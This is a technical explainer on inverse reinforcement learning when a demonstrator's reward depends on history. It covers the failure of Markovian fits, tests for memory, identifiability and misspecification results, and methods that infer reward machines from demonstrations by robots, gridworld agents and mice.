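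The order also matters when circumstances change. Suppose the commuter always walks to work and takes the bus home. An observer can fit this behavior perfectly with a reward of +1 for each of those choices and −1 for the alternatives. Under that reward, taking the bus to work and walking home is the worst of the four arrangements. If the evening bus stops running, the inferred reward predicts that the commuter will walk both ways. The real commuter, who wants to walk one way and take the bus the other, will take the bus in the morning.

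## What happens when the demonstrator's reward depends on the past?

An observer who wrongly assumes a Markovian reward may see no sign of the mistake, because the fitting procedure can still converge and the fitted model can match the demonstrations on everything the procedure measures.

### A good fit to the wrong model

In the two-step example, a soft-optimal demonstrator receives a reward of 1 for choosing two different actions. It picks the first action at random and then switches with probability e / (1 + e), or about 0.73.

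The observer fits a reward of θ for each A and ends up with θ = 0:

| Actions | Demonstrator | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 13% | 25% |
| A, B | 37% | 25% |
| B, A | 37% | 25% |
| B, B | 13% | 25% |
| Average number of A's | 1 | 1 |

At θ = 0 the gradient is zero, because the demonstrator and the model both average one A per episode. The likelihood has a single peak in this problem, so no other θ fits better. The optimiser converges because the occupancies agree, but under the model the two actions differ only half the time.

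Making the Markovian reward more flexible by letting A have a different reward at each step doesn't help, because the second choice in the model is still independent of the first. The best model of that kind gives each action a probability of one half at both steps, which is the model the observer already has.

Matching the demonstrator's feature totals guarantees the same return only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. The true reward here is not such a sum, and the fitted model averages 0.5 per episode while the demonstrator averages 0.73. The observer would also arrive at θ = 0 if the demonstrator had the opposite goal and earned 1 for repeating an action.

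With a finite sample, the outcome can be worse. In 100 demonstrations, the number of A's differs from the number of B's about nine times in ten, and the estimate of θ is typically about 0.1 above or below zero. An agent that strictly maximises the estimated reward then takes A both times or B both times, and in either case earns nothing under the demonstrator's reward.

Robotics researchers have met the same problem when copying behaviour directly, without inferring a reward. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives the example of a demonstrator that starts left or right at random and keeps going that way until it reaches an end. Where demonstrators pass in both directions, a copy that sees only the current position will sometimes turn back. In the limit of a long course, the copy reaches an end in time on only 86% of attempts (1 −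 e⁻²), while the demonstrator always does. Giving the copy a clock would solve the problem in this example, but not in the two-step problem, where A and B are equally common at each step.

### What counts as evidence against the assumption

Cao and colleagues' theorem gives a Markovian reward for every stationary policy that assigns all actions positive probability. Behaviour in a single environment can therefore count against the Markovian assumption only if the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after different histories. *Chronos* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, defines a violation as two histories that end in the same present observation but lead the expert to different actions.

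Under a stationary policy, the action is independent of everything earlier given the current state, so π(a | h) = π(a | s) for every history h that ends in s. *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints* (2026) points out that the Markov property of a random process is also a conditional independence condition, so data can refute it, but the number of dependencies to check grows as we observe the process at more points in time.

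With enough data, such a test may always reject a stationary policy for human demonstrators. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), human experts are "inevitably non-Markovian" because they draw on earlier actions and unrecorded information even when they try not to. It would be more useful to know how much the past matters, and why.

A demonstrator's choices may seem to depend on the past because the observer is missing part of the state, even if the reward is Markovian. In a simulated task from *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to go left or right at two places, and one hidden variable settles both choices, so it goes left twice or right twice. To the observer, the second choice depends on the first, but the agent's reward is Markovian once the state includes the hidden variable. The paper's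 method keeps one base reward and adds a separate perturbation for each trajectory. In a version of the task where the two choices had separate hidden causes, the method learned a distinct pattern of perturbations for each of the four combinations of choices.

A hidden preference and a history-dependent reward can produce the same data. Suppose that in half of all episodes the demonstrator earns 1.66 for each A, and in the other half it earns 1.66 for each B. It takes its favoured action 84% of the time, so its two actions match in 73% of episodes. A demonstrator who earns 1 for repeating an action produces the same frequencies for all four trajectories. An observer who sees only these episodes can't tell whether the demonstrator is rewarded for repetition or has a preference that the data set doesn't record.

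A fixed hidden preference for A or B can't explain a switching rate of 73%, because a demonstrator that favours the same action at both steps will repeat its first action at least half the time, however strong the preference. A hidden plan such as "A first, then B" could still explain it.

### How much data a test needs

One test for the two-step demonstrator is to compare its second actions after A with those after B. The demonstrator switches actions 73% of the time, while a stationary policy with the same action frequencies would switch 50% of the time. After about 19 episodes, this difference is twice its standard error.

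The test has to use the sequences themselves, because summary statistics can match even when the sequences differ. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), on the reliability of agents built from language models, generated 15 sets of traces from a process in which the next step depends on the previous two, then fitted a model in which it depends only on the previous one. A check on how long the traces took to reach an end state rejected the one-step model in none of the 15 sets, while a direct comparison between models with shorter and longer memories rejected it in all 15. An observer who compares only occupancies is relying on the first kind of check.

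In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) measured how fast evidence of memory builds up in environments whose responses depend on the past through a small finite-state machine. They compared the true machine with a memoryless model. After 40 trajectories of eight steps, the data favoured the true machine by more than 60 million to one in all four simulated environments. The logarithm of these odds grew roughly in proportion to the number of trajectories. With only two trajectories, 7 of 12 runs in one environment wrongly favoured the memoryless model, but with ten, only 1 of 48 runs across the four environments did.

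These numbers are probably optimistic for IRL. Murjani and Patel tested how an environment responds rather than how a demonstrator chooses, and they already had the correct machine to compare with the memoryless one. Someone observing a demonstrator usually has to search for an alternative to the memoryless machine as well.

Longer memories also require more data. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) studies the related problem of certifying from past records that a new policy would improve on the old one. In its simulated memory tasks, the evidence from each episode was inversely proportional to the number of possible cue sequences. With two possible cues per step, an eight-cue task would take roughly 64 times as many episodes as a two-cue task. The same scaling affects a test on demonstrators, because each particular history appears less often as histories get longer.

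Tests that don't specify what the agent might be remembering can miss a good deal of dependence on the past. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a score based on whether earlier observations improve predictions that already use the present one. Added noise that carried over from step to step significantly reduced performance in 13 of 16 combinations of environment and algorithm, but the score detected it in only 7.

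Murjani and Patel prove that if two models give the same probability to every history that the data-collecting policy can produce, no amount of data from that policy will change the odds between them. This is because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is always 1. In their example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner's records can't show whether lateness persists into the next period, because the planner never ships on that route then.

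A demonstrator's behavior may not reveal whether its reward depends on the past. Suppose the coffee robot has only had a chance to deliver after someone ordered. A robot rewarded for every delivery would have behaved the same as one rewarded only for delivering ordered coffee, so watching more mornings like these wouldn't help tell them apart. The observer needs to see a morning when nobody orders. Murjani and Patel's algorithm finds an experiment that distinguishes a given pair of models, in time proportional to the product of the two machines' sizes.

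### What remains open if any history can matter

Suppose the observer gives up the Markov assumption and allows any reward r(h, a), where h is the whole history so far. The identifiability theorem still works if we treat each history as a state, as we can confirm for an episode of fixed length by working backwards from the last step. The policy must give every action positive probability after every history, and v can be any function of the history that is zero at the end of the episode. The matching reward is then

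r(h, a) = λ log π(a | h) + v(h) − γ E[v(h′) | h, a]

Here h′ is the history one step later. For any such policy, some reward of this form fits, even if the policy acts differently in the same state after different histories. That behaviour is the only kind that could be evidence against a Markovian reward, but it can't be evidence against an unrestricted one.

The ambiguity also grows, from one undetermined number per state to one per history. With 16 states, 4 actions and deterministic transitions, the count rises from 16 to about 5.6 million over 10 steps.

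If the reward can also depend on what happens after the action, there is a second source of ambiguity. The formula above then gives only the expected reward. Applying it to two rewards r₁ and r₂ with the same policy and soft values V₁ and V₂, and subtracting, gives

E[r₂ − r₁ | h, a] = γ E[Φ(h′) | h, a] − Φ(h), where Φ = V₁ − V₂

This equation constrains only the averages, so the rewards themselves can differ by

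r₂ − r₁ = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h) + ε

where ε may depend on the history, the action and the next state, as long as its mean is zero given the history and the action. Conversely, any change of this form leaves the policy as it was, provided that Φ is zero at the end of the episode. These are potential shaping and S′-redistribution, with histories in place of states.

Shaping a reward with a potential over histories can change the demonstrator's apparent motive. With γ = 1, let Φ be 1 while an order for coffee is outstanding and 0 otherwise. The original robot earns 1 for serving an order. After shaping, it earns 1 when the order arrives and nothing for serving it, and it loses 1 if the day ends with the order still outstanding. The original robot seems to like serving coffee, while the shaped one seems to dislike leaving a colleague without it. Yet both receive the same total reward on every possible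 day, so they behave the same.

The zero-mean term covers rewards that depend on luck. Suppose a traffic light is green half the time, whatever the driver does. Adding c to the reward when the light is green and subtracting c when it is red doesn't affect the driver's choices. This holds even if c depends on the journey so far, such as 1 at the first light and 100 after three reds in a row. An observer therefore can't learn from the driving how much the driver minds a fourth red light.

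In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible outcome, so ε must be zero. Only the potential remains, and it changes every return from a given starting state by the same amount, −Φ(h₀). Behaviour therefore determines the return of each complete trajectory up to a constant. In the two-step example, the frequencies imply that trajectories with a switch are worth exactly 1 more than those without.

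The frequencies don't determine when the agent receives that 1. The agent might receive it at the second step, for switching actions. Or it might receive 1 immediately for starting with A and lose it by repeating A, while an agent that starts with B receives 1 for taking A next. Both rewards give the same totals for all four action sequences. If the episode is shortened to one step, an agent with the first reward takes A half the time, and an agent with the second takes it 73% of the time.

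### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Participants on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, have debated a more general objection. Any deterministic behaviour, however pointless, maximises expected utility if the utility is 1 for every history in which the agent does what it would in fact do and 0 for every other history. If every behaviour maximises some utility over histories, saying that an agent maximises one tells us nothing. The reward λ log π(a | h) is the soft-optimal version of the same construction.

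This objection is correct for unrestricted history-dependent rewards. An observer who can always find a reward that fits learns nothing from finding one, and can't use it to make predictions about unseen histories. But the argument depends on the observer treating all utilities as equally good candidates, which isn't necessary.

One approach is to restrict the candidate rewards, as Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) do in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* by considering only those that a reward machine with a limited number of nodes can produce. They assume the observer knows how the demonstrator acts after every sequence of events that can occur, up to some length. They prove that a finite length is enough to recover the machine, up to a class of equivalent machines, and calculate a sufficient length from the number of states and the limit on nodes. Without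 that limit, no finite length would be enough, because a larger machine could always start to behave differently one step later.

Another reply is to weight the candidate rewards so that complicated ones need more evidence than simple ones. "Earn 1 for switching" describes the two-step demonstrator with a single number, and the same rule would cover an episode of a thousand steps. A table of utilities would need a separate entry for every history of that length.

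Murjani and Patel's experiments illustrate the advantage of giving implausible structures a low weight instead of excluding them. They started from 229 possible structures for a small machine and used a verbal description of the environment to decide which were plausible. When a false description excluded the true structure, no amount of data could recover it. When they gave the structures the description ruled out any weight at all, the data eventually corrected the mistake. An observer who assumes a Markovian reward gives every history-dependent reward a probability of zero, so no amount of data can correct that assumption if it is wrong.

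Both replies assume that the observer knows how rewards lead to behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that if this link is unknown too, many combinations of a reward and a way of acting on it fit the same behaviour. It cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to pick out the right one. For example, an agent that always takes the best action under a reward r behaves exactly like one that always takes the worst action under −r, and the two explanations are almost equally simple. Assuming soft-optimality rules out the second explanation.

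Even an unrestricted reward makes testable predictions if it must stay the same when the environment changes. Suppose a new rule prevents the two-step demonstrator from taking A twice. The returns inferred earlier imply that it will now choose A then B 42% of the time, B then A 42%, and B twice 16%. Different frequencies would show that either the inferred reward or the assumption of soft-optimality is wrong, or both. Someone could save the theory by letting the reward depend on the new rule as well, but the theory would then again make no testable predictions.

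### What the theory of misspecification covers

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, which introduces a series of papers on learning rewards, describes discounted Markovian rewards as the current default for expressing goals, but not obviously the right choice. It argues that because no model of human behaviour will be perfectly accurate, IRL is feasible only if small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward.

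In Skalse and Abate's framework, f is the rule that the observer believes turns rewards into policies, and g is the rule that the demonstrator actually follows. The observer sees a policy g(R) and infers some reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R, for instance because the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require that f can produce every policy that g can. Otherwise the observer might see behaviour that is impossible under the assumed model, and the inferred reward would depend on details of the algorithm.

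A demonstrator with a history-dependent reward falls outside this framework, where all rewards have the form R(s, a, s′) and all policies are stationary. If the demonstrator's choices vary with the past, no reward in the framework produces its policy. The observer could average the demonstrator's choices in each state to get a stationary policy, but the true reward would still not be among the candidates, so the inferred reward couldn't be equivalent to it. The two-step example fits this description, and the theorems don't establish how bad the result will be.

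An older result that Skalse and Abate cite is more directly relevant. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that leaves out some of the features the true reward depends on can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. A coffee reward without the order flag leaves out such a feature.

Skalse and Abate's theorems apply once the observer has added the right memory to the state, because the reward is then Markovian. Skalse and Abate prove that the maximum causal entropy model always recovers the right order of policies even if the observer has the wrong weight on the entropy bonus, but that no such guarantee holds for any other error, including wrong transition probabilities. For example, the observer's transition probabilities for the flag are slightly wrong if the observer assumes that a coffee order stays open until the robot delivers, when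 in fact colleagues occasionally give up and leave.

Skalse and Abate measure the damage using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how badly an agent could do under one reward by optimising the other. They show that, however small the error in the transition probabilities, no bound below 0.5 on this distance holds for all rewards. At 0.5, the two rewards have almost nothing in common. Like the earlier result on transfer to a new environment, this one relies on S′-redistribution, so it doesn't apply if the reward can depend only on the state and action. A slightly wrong discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions make a difference. The theorem about discount factors compares two constant discounts, so it doesn't cover a demonstrator whose discount depends on what has happened.

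Skalse and Abate also consider demonstrators whose policy is always close to what the model predicts. This might describe someone whose reward depends only slightly on the past, if the observer averages their choices in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model, including soft-optimality, can guarantee that a nearly correct policy gives a nearly correct reward. The guarantee fails because of rewards near zero. For example, a reward of 0.1 for each A and a reward of −0.1 for each A lead to nearly identical soft-optimal behaviour, with A chosen 52% or 48% of the time, but to opposite behaviour in an agent that strictly optimises them.

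Skalse and Abate think that rewards so close to zero are unlikely in practice, and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum size. This is reasonable if the demonstrator's reward is Markovian. But in the two-step example, the demonstrator has a clear goal that the assumed reward can't express, and the observer's estimate is near zero. A minimum size would force the observer to infer a definite preference for A or for B when the demonstrator has neither.

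## Can the missing memory be inferred from demonstrations?

An observer who suspects that a demonstrator's reward depends on the past has to work out which parts of the past matter. Several methods can do this in small environments by modelling the demonstrator's memory as a finite-state machine and searching for a machine that would explain the behaviour.

### Why the whole history is a useless memory

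Any reward becomes Markovian if the state includes the entire history. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call this unrolling. In the unrolled process, the agent receives no reward until the last step, when it receives R(τ) for the whole trajectory τ. The last state is the trajectory itself, so this reward depends only on the current state.

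But the unrolled process is a tree, and the observer has to learn about each branch separately. Suppose the coffee robot has served a 9:00 order on a thousand mornings. If an order comes at 9:05 for the first time, a reward function that fits those mornings can assign any value to that new branch.

A useful memory has to lump histories together, and an observer in IRL has to find out which ones.

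### Reward machines

A reward machine does this lumping. It has a finite set of nodes U, a starting node u₀, a finite list of events and two tables, δ_u and δ_r. When event e occurs at node u, the machine moves to node δ_u(u, e) and gives the reward δ_r(u, e). A labelling function L assigns an event to each state of the environment, so that the machine can run alongside the environment.

For the coffee task, suppose the office is in one of three states at each five-minute step: a colleague asks for coffee (request), the robot hands one over (delivery), or neither happens (quiet). The robot can make coffee, which leads to a delivery at the next step, or it can wait. Each state is its own event, and the machine needs two nodes:

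| Node | Request | Delivery | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (start) | Go to "waiting", pay 0 | Stay, pay 0 | Stay, pay 0 |
| Waiting | Stay, pay 0 | Go to "idle", pay 1 | Stay, pay 0 |

If the morning's events are request, quiet, delivery, the machine moves to "waiting", stays there, and then returns to "idle" with a reward of 1. If the events are quiet, quiet, delivery, it stays at "idle" throughout and gives no reward.

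The product of the environment and the machine is an MDP whose states are pairs (s, u):

P′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′(s, u, s′) = δ_r(u, L(s′))

The reward depends only on the current node and the next state, so it is Markovian in the product. The coffee product has 3 × 2 = 6 states however long the morning lasts, while the unrolled process has 3¹² (more than half a million) histories after one hour.

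If the observer knows the nodes and transitions, any IRL method for Markovian rewards can fit δ_r on the product. Finding them is the hard part, though it is easier for an agent that receives rewards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) trains agents that infer a reward machine while learning a task, even when the detector that reports events makes mistakes. These agents do about as well as agents with a handwritten machine, but unlike an observer in IRL, they can see whether each attempt succeeded.

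### Tasks that either succeed or fail

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia simplify the problem by considering only Boolean specifications, which are rules that each trajectory either satisfies or violates, such as "touch a red tile and then a blue one". A trajectory has a return of θ if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. For each candidate rule, the observer sets θ so that a soft-optimal agent would satisfy the rule as often as the demonstrator did, then computes how likely the demonstrations are.

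A direct calculation has to cover the whole unrolled tree, so the computation grows exponentially with the length of the episode. But most of the tree is redundant. If an agent must avoid lava, for example, every continuation fails once it steps in, so a single node can stand for all of them. More generally, the method merges identical subtrees and skips decisions that don't affect success. Skipping a decision would also drop its entropy bonus. When |A| actions all have the value α, the soft value is log(|A| exp α) = α + log |A|, so the program adds log |A| for each skipped decision and the result matches the direct calculation.

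The compressed tree is a binary decision diagram, a data structure engineers use to check circuits. For a given task, the diagram's size grows at most linearly with episode length, and the program can build it without first building the full tree. The total running time is polynomial in the episode length and in the number of nodes a machine needs to monitor the task. If monitoring requires a separate node for every history, the running time becomes exponential again.

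Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on six demonstrations in an eight-by-eight grid. The agent had to reach a recharging tile within ten steps, avoid lava and, if it stepped in water, visit a drying tile before recharging. In one demonstration it kept slipping and ran out of time, but the true rule was still the most likely of the eight candidates. The demonstrations were about 160,000 times as likely under the true rule as under the runner-up, which left out the requirement to avoid lava. The diagram for the true rule had only 577 nodes.

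This comparison only ranks rules that somebody has already written down. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead search among finite automata. An automaton is like a reward machine, except that it only accepts or rejects a sequence. In their example, an agent slips into water, makes a detour to a drying tile and then heads for the recharging tile. If the search starts with the rule "avoid lava and recharge", the detour is surprising, since the agent could have gone straight from the water to the recharging tile. The algorithm therefore tentatively labels the direct path as breaking the true rule, and searches for a small automaton that rejects it. It repeats this with the new automaton, favouring automata with short descriptions that make the demonstrations likely.

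When the search already included the requirements to recharge and avoid lava, it could find the drying rule from one unfinished demonstration. It found a good automaton in fewer than six rounds. Without those requirements built in, it found the drying rule from two complete demonstrations. The best automata still differed from the true one on some sequences that the agent's behaviour could not distinguish. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also point out that no demonstration on a map without lava can reveal a rule about lava.

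### Asking a teacher

Memarian and others (2020) add a teacher who knows the task. According to Topper and colleagues, the method learns an automaton with L*, a standard 1987 algorithm, and then infers a reward for each pair of environment state and automaton node. The teacher says whether given event sequences complete the task. If some continuation completes the task after one sequence but not after another, the two sequences belong at different nodes. In the coffee task, "request" and "quiet" belong at different nodes because a delivery completes the task only after the request. The teacher also checks each finished automaton and gives a counterexample if it is wrong.

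This makes the memory much easier to find, but as Topper and colleagues note, the teacher's answers implicitly contain reward information. The method also assumes that the task either succeeds or fails, so it can't represent a preference for strong coffee over weak.

Memarian and others also applied IRL without memory to rewards that depend on history. According to Topper and colleagues, it performed poorly, "often resulting in no reward at all". The same can happen to an agent that strictly maximises the fitted Markovian reward in the two-step example.

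### A posterior over machines

Topper and colleagues infer reward machines from demonstrations without a teacher and allow rewards other than 0 and 1. They assume that the demonstrator's action probabilities are proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. They set α = 50, so the demonstrator rarely chooses an action much worse than the best one.

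The demonstrations consist of states, actions and the events before each action. To evaluate a candidate machine R, the program runs each event sequence through R to find the node that the demonstrator would have been at. It then computes Q in the product of the environment and R. The posterior probability of R is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ exp(αQ_R(sᵢ, uᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(αQ_R(sᵢ, uᵢ, a))

where D is the set of demonstrations and uᵢ is the node under R. The prior P(R) favours simple machines. Each transition has a prior probability of 3/5 of staying at the same node and 3/4 of paying nothing.

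There are too many possible machines to check them all. With three events and two possible rewards, there are 4,096 two-node machines, about 10 million three-node machines and about 69 billion four-node machines. Older Bayesian methods sample many rewards and average them, but it is unclear how to average machines. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable machine.

The search for a machine uses simulated annealing, which starts with a random candidate and repeatedly proposes changes. It always accepts improvements and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. A "temperature" controls how often it accepts worse candidates, and falls as the search goes on. Changing one transition at a time was not enough, because escaping from a wrong machine often requires several changes at once. The final version starts by changing about half of the entries in the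 machine's two tables at each step and ends by changing one or two.

Topper and colleagues also had to adjust the usual acceptance rule. With α = 50, small differences between machines produce enormous likelihood ratios, which would swamp the prior. They therefore apply the temperature T to the likelihood alone, and accept a change from R₁ to R₂ with probability

min(1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) × P(R₂) / P(R₁))

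They tested the method on three gridworlds. One was the recharging task with lava and water. In another, the agent had to bring coffee to an office without walking into decorations. In the third, one coffee machine made weak coffee, worth 1 at the office, and another made strong coffee, worth 2. For each gridworld, they kept the best machine the method produced in three runs, trained an agent on it, and averaged the agent's reward over 100 episodes.

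| Gridworld | Nodes | Demonstrations | Demonstrator's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak and strong coffee | 4 | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can beat the demonstrator because the demonstrator is noisy, while the learner fully optimises the inferred reward. An agent that delivered one strong coffee in every episode would earn an average of 2.0.

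These are good results, but Topper and colleagues gave the search the events, the possible reward values and the exact number of nodes in the true machine, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The learner was also tested in the same gridworlds as the demonstrations. A wrong machine can lead to the right policy there, so the scores are weaker evidence that the inferred machines would work elsewhere.

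### Different behaviour means different nodes

Shehab and colleagues need only an upper limit on the number of nodes, and they can prove when they have enough data. Their 2025 method starts with the demonstrator's policy as a function of the current state s and the sequence σ of events so far, including the current one:

π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u), where u is the node that the machine reaches after σ

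Only the demonstrator knows u.

Two machines are policy-equivalent if soft-optimal agents with those machines have the same policy π(a | s, σ). For example, renaming the nodes gives an equivalent machine, as does potential shaping in the product. Behaviour in the given environment can't distinguish equivalent machines, so an observer can recover at most the equivalence class. For a machine with one node, this is the familiar ambiguity of Markovian rewards.

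The method relies on the rule that if the demonstrator's action probabilities in the same state differ after two event sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. If they led to the same node, the demonstrator would be at the same point in the product both times and would have the same action probabilities. The converse doesn't hold, because a demonstrator can behave identically at two different nodes.

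Finding the nodes and transitions then becomes a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem. The question in such a problem is whether some assignment of true or false to a list of variables meets a list of logical conditions, and there are fast programs for answering it. Here there is one variable for each possible transition, such as "a request leads from node 1 to node 2". The main conditions are:

- each event leads from each node to exactly one node
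- two sequences that lead to different behaviour in the same state end at different nodes.

The program starts with one node and adds more until it finds a machine that meets the conditions. It never returns a one-node machine if the demonstrator acted differently in the same state after different event sequences.

We can solve the coffee task by hand. We assume the observer knows how the robot acts after every event sequence up to some length, and we write R, D and Q for request, delivery and quiet. The robot's behaviour in the request state is always the same, because someone is always waiting then. Its behaviour in the delivery state is also constant, because nobody is waiting then, so only its behaviour in the quiet state is informative.

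| Maximum length | What the observer learns | Two-node machines left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 64 |
| 2 | The robot acts differently after RQ than after Q, QQ or DQ | 4 |
| 3 | It acts after RRQ as it does after RQ, and after RDQ as it does after Q | 1 |

With sequences of length 1, even a one-node machine fits. At length 2, the observer needs two nodes. A quiet step must leave the node unchanged, a request must lead from node 1 to node 2, and a delivery at node 1 must have no effect. Sequences of length 2 don't determine what a second request or a delivery does at node 2. Sequences of length 3 determine both, leaving only the correct machine.

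The observer still has to find the rewards. Shehab and colleagues construct the product and use their earlier linear-algebra method to find values of δ_r that would produce the observed policy. Unlike finding the nodes, this step requires the transition probabilities and assumes soft-optimality.

This makes the first step robust but limits what we can learn from it. The step finds whatever memory the behaviour depends on, even if that memory has nothing to do with the reward. For example, modelling a mechanic who remembers earlier tests because the fault is hidden would also require a machine with several nodes. Shehab and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction and restrict their method to memory that comes from the task.

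### How much history is enough?

Shehab and colleagues prove that a machine that fits the behaviour after all sequences of up to |S|N² events also fits the behaviour after longer ones. Here |S| is the number of states in the environment and N is the limit on the number of nodes.

To prove this, we run the true machine and a candidate side by side. Each moment has an environment state, a node of the true machine and a node of the candidate, so there are at most |S|N² combinations. A sequence of more than |S|N² events must repeat a combination. Cutting out the part between two repeats leaves a shorter sequence that ends at the same combination, and we can keep cutting until at most |S|N² events remain.

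Suppose that a candidate fits all sequences of up to |S|N² events but fails on a longer pair, meaning that the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after the two sequences but the candidate puts them at the same node. Shortening each sequence as above doesn't change its final state or its final node in either machine. The demonstrator therefore still acts differently after the shortened sequences, and the candidate still puts them at the same node. So the candidate also fails on a short pair, which contradicts the assumption.

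The observer usually needs sequences far shorter than the bound. For the coffee task, the bound is 3 × 2² = 12, but length 3 was enough. In one experiment, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order, on a grid of 16 cells where it sometimes slips. The true machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 × 4² = 256. With sequences of length 6, the program found six machines, which differed only in the names of the three nodes other than the start. An observer can safely stop there, because the true machine always satisfies the conditions, so if every solution within the node limit is a renaming of the same machine, that machine is the true one.

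The sequence length required depends on the layout of the environment. In a nine-cell version with a hallway between the rooms, the agent takes longer to reach each new room, and the program needed sequences of length 9.

An optional condition speeds up the search. In many tasks, an event's duration doesn't matter, so staying in room A for three steps has the same effect as staying for one. If the observer knows this, the program can discard pairs that differ only in repetitions. In the patrol task, this reduced the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solving time from 7 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

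### A thousand machines for one task

Shehab and colleagues also study a robot that stacks three coloured blocks on three piles, with 60 possible arrangements. When the task was to produce three arrangements in order, sequences of length 9 were enough to recover the true machine.

A second stacking task was harder. The robot had to produce two arrangements in order without passing through a forbidden one. Success earned a reward of 1 per step forever, while passing through the forbidden arrangement gave 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for failure. But after either outcome, nothing the robot does affects its reward, so it behaves the same way in both cases, acting completely at random.

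The program recovered a smaller machine when limited to three nodes, but with a limit of four it found more than 1,000 machines that fitted sequences of length 8. Shehab and colleagues conclude that recovering a unique four-node machine would take longer sequences. Longer sequences can rule out some candidates, but sequences of any length can't distinguish the success node from the failure node, because the robot behaves identically at both.

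This choice doesn't matter for predicting the robot's behaviour. The discount factor in these experiments is 0.99, so a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted total of about 100. A machine with a single final node that gave a reward of about 100 for success and 0.2 for failure would therefore lead the robot to act in the same way. The choice matters if someone wants to read the machine to find out what the robot counts as success.

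### Finite demonstrations, a robot arm and mice

In practice, the observer has to estimate the policy from a sample, and random variation can make behaviour look different when it isn't. The journal version of the 2025 paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, therefore uses a confidence test that treats two event sequences as leading to different nodes only if the difference in behaviour is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The test needs a lot of data. Suppose there are four actions, and the demonstrator takes one of them 25 percentage points more often after one sequence than after the other, and another 25 points less often. At the 5% level, the test needs about 200 visits to the same state after each sequence to detect this difference.

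In the first stacking task, 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps left 24 possible machines, and 5,000 left four. A million left only the true machine, under two namings of its states. In the task with the forbidden arrangement, both 1,000 and a million demonstrations left four machines. The sequences that would have distinguished them were rare because the robot acted at random after the forbidden arrangement.

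A few false differences usually get through the test, and a single one can make the SAT problem unsolvable. The program therefore looks for the machine that satisfies the most conditions on pairs. Shehab and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to touch three targets in order. They used a million trajectories and divided the arm's positions and speeds into 17.4 million states. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the apparent differences were false, and no machine satisfied all the conditions. Searching for the machine that satisfied the most conditions left two candidates, the same two that remained when the researchers removed the false differences by hand.

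The only real demonstrators were mice that had gone without water. They explored a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which had a water spout. Given 200 trajectories of 22 steps and a limit of two nodes, the program found a machine in which a mouse first looks for water and then explores or goes home. This agrees with what biologists had seen the mice do, but the model's policy matched the detailed behaviour poorly, and allowing a third node didn't help. The distance between the model's policy and the observed one was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a mouse that moves at random.

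Sparse data may account for part of this. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, which a soft-optimal model can't reproduce, so the researchers raised them to 0.05. A machine of this kind may also be a poor model of the mice. For example, a goal that switches after a while, whether or not the mouse has drunk, could produce similar trajectories.

### Learning the events as well

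All of these methods assume that the observer already knows which events matter. That knowledge is a large part of the answer, since someone who lists "request" and "delivery" as events has already guessed what the robot might care about. In April 2026, Shehab and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their new method finds the nodes and transitions together with the labelling function, which assigns events to states. The reward values still have to be found with the earlier method.

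The SAT problem gets an extra set of variables, such as "cell 7 counts as event B", and the conditions now compare sequences of states rather than events. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two state sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. The sufficient length is still |S|N², and the proof is nearly identical.

In the patrol task, the new method received only the cells that the agent visited and its action probabilities. With sequences of length 9, it recovered the machine and the division of the grid into rooms. It found 36 solutions, which differ only in how they name the nodes (six ways) and the rooms (six ways, because the label of the first cell is fixed). It also succeeded on a warehouse task, in which a robot carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone.

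The main obstacle is the number of state sequences. At length 9, the patrol task has 382,000 of them, and they form 414 million pairs with different behaviour, which take up nearly 25 GB. One version of the method therefore chooses which sequences to look at. It starts with short sequences and collects machines that fit them. It then looks for a pair of longer sequences that about half of these machines put at the same node and half at different nodes, and checks how the demonstrator acts after each. If the demonstrator acts differently, the machines that put both sequences at the same node are wrong. If the demonstrator acts the same, the observer can't rule out any machines, since different nodes can lead to the same behaviour.

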